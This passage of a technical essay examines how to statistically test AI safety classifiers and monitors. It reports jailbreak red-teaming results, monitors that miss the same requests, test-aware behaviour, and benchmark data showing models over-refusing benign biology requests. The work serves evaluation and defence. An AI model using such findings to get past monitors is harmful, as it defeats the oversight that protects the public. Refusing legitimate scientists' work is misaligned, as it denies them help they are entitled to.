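For the biology assistant, the developer declares the tolerance as a share of harmless requests from working life scientists. That excludes the general public, but virologists could still receive most of the refusals. Showing a rate of at most 0.5% separately in ten fields would take 39,000 requests at the same passing probability. Checking a looser tolerance of 5% for each field takes only 124 requests per field, with two refusals allowed, and a field with a true rate of 1% passes 87% of the time.

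### What two generations of Anthropic's classifiers achieved

Anthropic's classifiers show how large the trade-off can be in practice. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None found one, but the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chatbot.

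The researchers then built an improved version for chemical weapons and chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within declared ceilings on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Two other sets of prompts had ceilings of 5%. This matches the order of priorities in the Neyman–Pearson method, but the researchers compared observed rates, rather than upper confidence bounds, with the ceilings.

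On 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. It also cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. However, the thousands of hours of human attacks were against the prototype. The paper's best evidence on false refusals therefore comes from the improved version and its best evidence on unsafe passes from the prototype, so the two can't be combined to satisfy the joint rule.

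Anthropic later invited the public to attack a version designed to block questions about chemical weapons. According to the company's announcement, four participants got through all eight questions by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

The announcement also says that the 0.38-point rise was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the system met a tolerance. A significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the classifiers add no refusals, and data from a small sample rarely do, even when the assumption is false. If refusals rose from 2 in one sample of 200 conversations to 6 in another, the difference would not be significant, even though the rise of 2 percentage points would be four times a tolerance of 0.5 points.

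To show that a system meets a tolerance, the developer has to assume that the rise in false refusals is too large and collect enough data to reject that assumption. A rise of 0.38 points in 5,000 conversations is 19 extra refusals. If the classifiers caused those 19 and prevented none, the upper bound on the rise is 0.56 points, so the data would show that the system meets a tolerance of 0.6 points but not one of 0.5.

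Of 1,000 chemistry-related queries from WildChat, the language model alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. That additional 3.4% is about nine times the rise in refusals that the classifiers caused in general traffic.

The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, reports results for both errors on one system. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month in a shadow deployment on production traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real requests without affecting the replies. It flagged 0.05% of those requests. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts against it over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability.

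The paper compares the 0.05%, which is a share of individual queries, with a "refusal rate" of 0.38% for the earlier system, which was a rise in refusals per conversation. A fairer comparison is with the paper's own rebuilt version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic, making the improvement about a third rather than nearly eightfold. Some of the flagged queries may also have been dangerous, so the false-refusal rate could be lower than 0.05% across all traffic, though it could be many times higher for biologists.

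Neither the new system's one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts nor the earlier design's 13 in 695,000 is an unsafe-pass rate. The comparison is also not firm evidence that the new system is harder to break. Even if every attempt were an independent trial, the upper bound for the new system would be 0.024 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, which is above the 0.019 observed for the earlier design.

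### Two biology benchmarks that measure both errors

*RefusalBench* tests for both false refusals and unsafe passes, using closely matched sets of three prompts with a benign, a borderline and a dual-use target. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models. They also wrote 15 control prompts that openly ask for help making something more harmful, which any well-calibrated model should refuse.

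| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Control prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.667 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.132 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.787 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.004 |

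Youden's J is the share of dual-use prompts refused minus the share of benign prompts refused. It is close to zero for a model that treats both kinds alike, whether it refuses nearly everything, like Kimi K2.6, or answers nearly everything, like Llama 3.3. A model that met both of the developer's declared values would have a J of at least 0.985 between its hazardous and harmless requests. A high J does not prove that a model meets both values, because J weighs the two errors equally. A model with no false refusals and 1.5% unsafe passes would also have a J of 0.985.

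A test that only limits unsafe passes could not tell the two versions of Claude Opus apart, because both refused every dual-use prompt. Yet the newer version refused more than twice as many benign prompts. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression in calibration, which is true for the prompts they used. But their benchmark includes no jailbreaks, so the stricter filtering may stop attacks that it doesn't test.

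*RefusalBench* is too small to certify a tolerance of 0.5%. It has 47 benign prompts, and even a model that refused none of them would have an upper bound of 6.2% on its false-refusal rate, counting each prompt once. For a model that refused all 15 control prompts, the upper bound on the unsafe-pass rate for such prompts is 18%. The benchmark is much better at detecting gross over-refusal. It is also debatable whether models should refuse the dual-use prompts, because they describe legitimate research.

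The danger is plainly visible in matched prompts, but *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) hides it in the data of its 46 red-team tasks. This benchmark for AI agents also has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research. One routine task asks for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research. One red-team task asks for a way to produce "the protein in the FASTA file", and only an agent that inspects the file will find that the protein is a toxin.

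Wintermute and colleagues ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often. The two rates had a correlation of 0.91 across combinations. The researchers infer that the safeguards mostly react to words such as "pathogen", which are more common in the routine tasks.

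As a group, the red-team tasks received lower danger scores than the routine tasks. Lowering the threshold would block more of both, but it would never bring both unsafe passes and false refusals down to an acceptable level. However, the red-team tasks are deliberately hard, and most requests from attackers would presumably reveal more in their wording. Wintermute and colleagues also caution that routine tasks are not perfectly safe, so refusing one may reflect a strict policy rather than a mistake.

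In most combinations, a filter in the provider's API, not the model, produced the majority of refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks and the model itself declined another 4%. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, a summary by LatchBio, the company behind much of the work, quotes co-author Patrick Boyle describing his daily experience with frontier AI as "one of frustration". Boyle is a professional user, and a refusal rate averaged over all traffic would barely reflect his experience.

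### Separate limits for vetted users

If no classifier separates the requests well enough, a developer can use information outside the request, such as who sent it. A version for verified researchers can then answer the request about the 1918 influenza virus while the general-access assistant refuses it. Wintermute and colleagues likewise argue that a consumer assistant and a controlled platform for verified life scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

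The benefit can be large when few attackers have vetted accounts. Suppose the scores are four standard deviations apart, and people make 2,020 hazardous attempts a year, only 20 of them from vetted accounts.

| Policy | Harmless requests refused, general users | Harmless requests refused, vetted users | Expected unsafe passes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold for everyone | 4.7% | 4.7% | 20 |
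| Loose threshold for everyone | 0.5% | 0.5% | 156 |
| Strict for general users, loose for vetted users | 4.7% | 0.5% | 22 |

Vetted scientists would get about a ninth as many refusals, but the expected number of unsafe passes would rise by one or two a year. Putting the filter outside the model makes this arrangement practical, because the developer can change an account's threshold without retraining anything.

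The calculation holds only if attackers stay out of the vetted group. If 300 of the 2,020 attempts came from vetted accounts, through stolen credentials or dishonest insiders, the expected number of unsafe passes would be about 40. An attacker with a vetted account would need nine independent tries to have a better than even chance of succeeding, while an attacker with an ordinary account would need 69.

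A rate of 7.7% is also hard to defend for requests about mass-casualty weapons, however carefully the developer chooses its users. The developer could keep the 1% limit for the highest-risk stratum in both versions and relax only the stratum below, which contains the 1918 request. Vetted scientists would then get help with sensitive but legitimate work. But the strict threshold would still apply to harmless requests that resemble the most dangerous ones, so some false refusals would remain.

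Each version also needs its own test, since a result applies only to the configuration tested. The developer can run the same hazardous requests on both versions if it has not used the results from one to adjust the other. It still has to grade both sets of replies, and it needs a new sample of harmless requests, because verified researchers ask about different things from general users. To keep the overall chance of wrongly passing either version at 5%, it must limit the chance in each test to 2.5%, which requires larger samples.

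False refusals also burden legitimate users without credentials, including students, scientists between jobs and researchers at institutions that the developer doesn't recognise. In the example, general users still have 4.7% of their harmless requests refused, more than nine times the declared tolerance of 0.5%. The general-access version would therefore fail the joint test, and the developer would have to improve the classifier or declare a looser tolerance for that version before testing it.

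## Failure rates too small to show by direct testing

The biology assistant's developer can support a 1% limit with 667 hazardous requests. But the earlier calculation based on a year's harm also produced a limit of 0.005%, which takes about 60,000 trials without a failure to support at 95% confidence. A limit of 0.001% would take about 300,000. Experts can't write that many requests that differ enough to count as independent, so the developer has to replace most of the trials with an assumption to claim such a low rate.

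### The feasibility boundary

Kaur calculates the lowest failure rate that a clean test can provide evidence against. She compares an unsafe system, which fails at rate p, with an acceptable one, which fails at a fraction r of that rate:

1. For n clean trials, the likelihood ratio between the two systems is [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n, as in her release rule.
2. When p is small, the natural logarithm of this ratio is about −n × p × (1 − r).
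3. Let τ be the largest likelihood ratio that counts as enough evidence, and N the largest number of independent trials anyone could afford. A clean test can reach τ only if N × p × (1 − r) is at least −ln τ.
4. The lowest rate for which that is possible is therefore

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N × (1 − r))

The earlier figure of about 1.4 in 100,000 is 0.693/50,000. It assumes 100,000 trials, an acceptable failure rate half the unsafe one, and a clean test that only has to halve the odds that the system is unsafe. Halving the odds is a weak standard of evidence, since a system that fails at a rate of 1.4 in 100,000 would still pass all 100,000 trials 25% of the time. If a clean test has to reduce the odds by a factor of 100, the boundary rises to about 9 in 100,000.

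The figure of 100,000 trials is an assumption about cost, and a budget ten times larger would lower the boundary tenfold. The biology assistant's developer is limited more by its experts' time than by computing power. If the experts had time to write 3,000 independent requests, the boundary would be about 0.05% even by the weaker standard. More trials would not help if the model detected tests and behaved differently during them, because every trial would then measure only its behaviour under test.

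Whether a failure rate is too small to show by direct testing also depends on what the judge counts as a failure. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, which also counts borderline answers, makes failures more common and so can make their rate large enough to test directly. To bound the rate of the rarer, fully harmful answers, the developer must then assume what share of the counted failures they make up. If that share is one in 100, an upper bound of 0.1% on all counted failures gives 0.001% for the fully harmful ones. The developer would have to justify the assumed share, perhaps with results from a weaker version that failed more often.

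When failures are rare, finding one is much stronger evidence than finding none. With 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of one in 10,000, finding none lowers the odds that the system is unsafe by less than 3%, while finding exactly one nearly doubles them. The two results are equally strong evidence at an unsafe rate of about 0.13%, and at higher rates finding none is the stronger evidence.

### Eight public test suites

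Kaur compared eight public test suites with the boundary, using the number of prompts in each and a range of assumed failure rates. The table gives the chance that a system would get through five of the suites without a failure.

| Suite | Prompts | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 8% | 78% | 98% |
| StrongREJECT | 313 | 4% | 73% | 97% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 2% | 67% | 96% |
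| AdvBench | 520 | 0.5% | 59% | 95% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | under 0.1% | 12% | 81% |

Seven of the eight suites have at least the 299 prompts needed for a 1% limit, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A system that fails once in 10,000 prompts would show no failures on even the largest suite 81% of the time.

A suite can be large enough to support an upper limit on a model's failure rate but too small to show that one model is safer than another. If the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,679 prompts for each model.

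The audit covers only sample size. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless and measure false refusals, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, so a perfect score on either would give no upper bound on unsafe passes. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, which overstates the effective sample size of any suite that contains families of similar prompts.

### The same problem in aircraft software

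Engineers faced this problem decades earlier with flight-critical aircraft software. Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) discusses requirements as strict as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, supporting that figure at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

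They also showed that someone who starts with no particular belief about a program's failure rate, and then sees the program run for t hours without failing, should expect only about an even chance of another t hours without failure. Similarly, with a uniform prior on the biology assistant's failure rate, 299 clean requests leave a 50% chance that the next 299 will also be clean.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, including the rate at which faults disappear during debugging, redundant designs and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining such evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but not enough to meet the strictest requirements. How much the extra evidence can add is also an open question for the methods since proposed for language models.

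### Making rare failures common, then reweighting them

**Reweighted sampling**, which statisticians call importance sampling, makes failures more frequent during the test and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use it to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to one particular request:

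1. They alter the model so that it gives harmful replies more readily.
2. They sample replies to the request from the altered version.
3. They give each harmful reply a weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Harmless replies count as zero.
4. The average over all the replies is the estimated probability of harm for the original model.

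Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one gives the same reply once in ten. A thousand samples from the original model would probably contain no such replies, while a thousand from the altered model would contain about 100. Giving each of those 100 a weight of 1/1,000 and averaging over all thousand samples yields about one in 10,000, which is the original model's rate.

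Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B generated one reply per request by always choosing the likeliest next word, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one. Reweighting matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed about 500 samples to estimate a probability near one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which direct sampling found no harm, so it does not check the smallest estimates, one of which was 5 in a trillion.

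The method assumes that the altered model fails in all the ways the original can. If the altered model almost never fails in one of those ways, the samples will probably miss that kind of failure and the estimate will be too low, with no sign that anything is wrong. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which an outside regulator may not have.

Even with a perfect estimate for each sampled request, the developer's upper bound would still depend on how many requests it sampled. Suppose it draws 299 requests at random and establishes that each has zero chance of an unsafe pass. If one request in 100 across the declared mix produced an unsafe pass every time, a sample of 299 would still miss all of those requests 5% of the time, so the upper bound is still about 1%. Angell and colleagues found large differences even between rewordings with the same meaning. For one request and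 model, rewording raised the estimated probability of harm from about one in a million to 19%.

The same idea can guide which cases to test. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a method that learns where failures seem likely, tests those conditions more often, and reweights the results into an upper bound on the failure rate. In simulations of a car's cruise control and a drone, it gave tighter bounds than ordinary sampling. DNV says the guarantee holds only if the simulator is realistic and normal operation is described correctly. For the assistant, that description would be the declared mix of requests.

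Targeting saves trials after a clean test only if the developer knows where failures can occur. Suppose its experts are certain that every unsafe pass comes from one theme, which makes up 1% of the declared mix. If 299 requests from that theme produce no unsafe passes, the upper bound on the unsafe-pass rate is just under 1% for the theme and just under 0.01% for the whole mix. Ordinary sampling would need about 30,000 requests to reach the same bound. But if the other 99% of the mix could also fail, the 299 requests provide no evidence about it. A sampling scheme that draws some requests more often must draw others less often, so its upper bound after a clean test can't be lower than ordinary sampling's unless something rules out failures among the requests it draws less often.

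### Extrapolating from repeated draws

Another approach measures how failures increase over a small number of attempts and extends the curve to a larger number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, call their version SABER. They assume that each harmful goal has its own probability of success per attempt, and that these probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If attackers reach a share A of the goals within n attempts each, the predicted share within a larger number N is

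1 − (1 − A) × (n/N)^α

The parameter α depends on how many goals are very hard to reach. If attackers reach 20% of goals within 100 attempts, the formula predicts that they will reach 60% within 1,000 attempts if α is 0.3, but only 36% if α is 0.1. A method that looks weak on the first attempt can therefore overtake a stronger one later. Feng, Liu and colleagues saw this happen by the 15th attempt in tests of GPT-4.1-mini.

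Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000, SABER had an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. That is a good result, but the systems tested failed fairly often. If a test finds no failures, the best-fitting curve is flat at zero, so the method predicts no failures at any number of attempts. The beta distribution also implies that an attacker would eventually achieve every goal, which would be wrong for requests that a safeguard always blocks.

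Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, work mostly at Anthropic and extrapolate across requests instead of attempts. They want to know how dangerous the worst of, say, 90,000 requests will be after testing only 900:

1. For each test request, they measure the probability p that the model's reply shows the harmful behaviour.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest scores.
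3. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls along a nearly straight line at the top end. They fit that line to the ten scores.
4. They extend the line to a share of one in 90,000 and convert the score there back to a probability.

Forecasts for requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler model. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little computation. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku checked sampled replies for telltale words, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

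Jones and colleagues make up for the missing trials by assuming that the line stays straight beyond the last test result. They also assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, and they list uncertainty estimates as future work. If a forecast of one in a million is off by a factor of 50, the true rate could be one in 20,000, so the forecast can't serve as an upper confidence bound. It can still help a developer decide where to look for failures or how closely to monitor a system after release.

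Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts from their own estimates and found them reliable. They randomly split 7,725 reworded requests into a test set and a "deployment" set, so both sets probably contained versions of the same question. A deployment set of requests with new ideas would be a harder test.

### The time until the first unsafe output

A developer can also ask how many replies a model will give to a request before one is unsafe. In most tests no unsafe reply appears before the budget runs out, so the developer knows only that the true number is larger than the number sampled. Medical researchers use survival analysis for the same problem, when a study ends while most patients are still alive. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) combines survival analysis with conformal prediction, which calibrates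 predictions on known cases so that they hold for a stated share of new ones. This gives a lower bound on the number of replies before the first unsafe one. The method doesn't assume a particular distribution of failures, but new requests have to resemble the calibration requests.

Suppose such a bound puts the number of replies until the first unsafe one at 1,000 or more, and holds for 90% of new requests. The other 10% could produce an unsafe reply on the first attempt, so the unsafe-pass rate for first attempts could still be as high as 10%. To show a rate of one in 100,000, the bound would have to hold for 99,999 requests in 100,000, and calibrating it without further assumptions would take about 100,000 requests. The method is better suited to assessing the risk from attackers who send the same request repeatedly.

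### Proving that harm is possible

A language model builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. Its possible replies to a request form a tree, and the probability of each reply is the product of the token probabilities along its branch. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search this tree for harmful replies and add up their probabilities. Since the search may have missed some, the total is a lower bound on the chance of a harmful reply to that request. The bound needs no confidence level because it is calculated from the model's own probabilities instead of a random sample.

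For one request about explosives, the search showed that Llama 3.2 3B gives a harmful reply with a probability of at least 6 in 10 million. Ordinary sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful replies and put the probability between zero and 4.9%. The judge only looked for certain keywords, so "harmful" means a reply that contains one of them.

A lower bound can prove that a system is unsafe but not that it is safe. Nazeri and colleagues still use ordinary sampling and the exact binomial formula for their upper bounds. In principle, the tree could also provide an upper bound. If the search found harmless replies with a total probability of 99.999%, no more than one reply in 100,000 could be harmful. But when replies are long, the probability is spread over so many slightly different texts that no search could cover enough of them.

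### Campaigns that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

Kaur equates a failed campaign with about 4,400 clean prompts, assuming that a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. These rates are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure its own.

Suppose the campaign breaks a positive control, a model known to be unsafe, in nine of ten runs, and breaks a model accepted as safe in one of ten. At 95% confidence for each, the true break rates could be as low as 61% and as high as 39%. A failed campaign would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.65 instead of 0.11, and reducing the odds that the assistant is unsafe by a factor of 100 would take 11 failed campaigns instead of three. To narrow these bounds, the developer would have to run more trials on the reference models, which would offset the trials saved on the assistant.

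The result also has to carry over from the reference models to the assistant. Kaur warns that a model that notices it is being tested may behave more safely than the reference models did, which would make a failed campaign weaker evidence than the formula implies.

The comparison with 4,400 prompts concerns how far each result moves the odds, but the odds are on different questions. Testing with the prompts distinguishes a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, while the campaign distinguishes systems that experts can usually break from those they usually can't. An assistant that answers one hazardous request in 10,000 might resist every campaign, so ten failed campaigns would not show that its unsafe-pass rate is below one in 10,000. They would be better evidence on whether a determined attacker is likely to succeed, which may be what a regulator most wants to know.

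### Two layers that each miss 1%

Multiplying the failure rates of two safeguards gives their combined failure rate only if they fail independently. Under that assumption, if the model answers 1% of hazardous requests and a separate monitor misses 1%, only 0.01% get past both. The developer could then support a limit of one in 10,000 with two tests of 299 requests each.

That holds only if the two layers miss different requests independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same requests:

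joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between their misses.

| Correlation between the misses | Requests that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% |

If two layers each miss 1% of hazardous requests, a correlation of 0.01 between their misses roughly doubles the rate at which requests get past both. Some correlation is likely even when the layers work in completely different ways, because some requests are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 2% of hazardous requests are well disguised, and each layer misses 45% of those but only 0.1% of the rest. Each layer then misses about 1% overall. Even if the layers err independently within each group, about 0.4% of requests get past both, which is 40 times the 0.01% expected from multiplying the two overall miss rates.

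Measuring the overlap directly takes almost exactly as many requests as testing the 0.01% limit directly. The developer needs to know how often the monitor misses requests that the model answers. To collect 299 answered requests from a model that answers one in 100, the developer would have to send about 29,900. It could collect them faster from a weaker model, but would then have to assume that the monitor misses the same share of both models' failures.

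### How much monitors and refusals overlap

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured this overlap. He wrote 647 harmful requests in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, and sent them to Gemma 4 31B. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. He then ran seven monitors on the same requests, each set to flag 1% of a large sample of harmless ones.

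All seven monitors caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. For the four that read only the text of a request, the share was 1.1 to 6.4 times as large. When requests were worded indirectly, these four caught between 4% and 55% of those the model answered. If a model answered 1% of hazardous requests and a monitor caught 55% of those, the unsafe-pass rate would be 0.45%, regardless of how many of the refused requests the monitor caught.

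Combining monitors helped little. Of the 21 possible pairs, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Karne looked at 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more mildly. The best single monitor let 153 of them through while flagging 1% of harmless requests. The best pair let 108 through but flagged 1.8% of harmless requests, and at that rate the best single monitor let 116 through. All seven monitors together, held to 1%, let 184 through, which was more than the best single monitor did at the same rate.

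Retraining a monitor can reduce the overlap. When Karne retrained one on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, the share of answered requests it caught rose from 24% to 89%. His requests come from general benchmarks, so the figures may differ for requests about dangerous biology.

### A stack of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the safeguards in their stack one at a time and then all together, to see what happens when attackers adapt to each one. The table gives their results for Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. It also gives the share of harmless prompts that each safeguard refused, out of 100 written as counterparts to the harmful ones.

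| Safeguard | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 72% | 8% |
| Filter for unusual tokens | 74% | 8% |
| Probe of the model's early layers | 75% | 15% |
| Probe of the model's middle layers | 73% | 26% |
| Vote over altered copies of the prompt | 65% | 20% |
| System prompt that encourages refusal | 75% | 39% |
| Separate guard model | 3% | 26% |
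| All seven together | 2% | 83% |

The guard model provided nearly all of the protection. Attacks got past it 3% of the time and past the full stack 2% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Multiplying the success rates for the other six layers predicts that 14% of attacks would get past all six, but 57% did. The guard model was less effective against a second kind of attack, which got past it 19% of the time.

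The shared failures may have little to do with how the safeguards work. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model tended to succeed on the same harmful tasks, with a correlation of 0.62. The correlation between any two safeguards' failures was at most 0.03 higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Most of the overlap came from some tasks being easier than others, so safeguards that look different may still fail on the same tasks.

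Each layer can also add false refusals, and the system prompt added the most although it stopped no attacks. The full stack refused 83% of the first set of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% calculated from separate tests of each safeguard. Its refusals included 23 prompts that no safeguard refused on its own, because some safeguards change the text or model state that others then examine. The full stack also refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in a second set. Both sets contain prompts that resemble harmful ones, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals.

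The biology assistant's 0.5% limit on refusals of harmless requests would have to cover all layers combined. Suppose one classifier with normally distributed scores refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and misses 1% of hazardous ones. If the developer adds a second classifier of the same quality and allows each to refuse 0.25% of harmless requests, both need higher thresholds, and each then misses 1.8% of hazardous requests. If their misses are independent, only 0.03% of hazardous requests get past both. If the correlation between their misses is above about 0.54, more than 1% get past both, and the pair is less safe than the single classifier.
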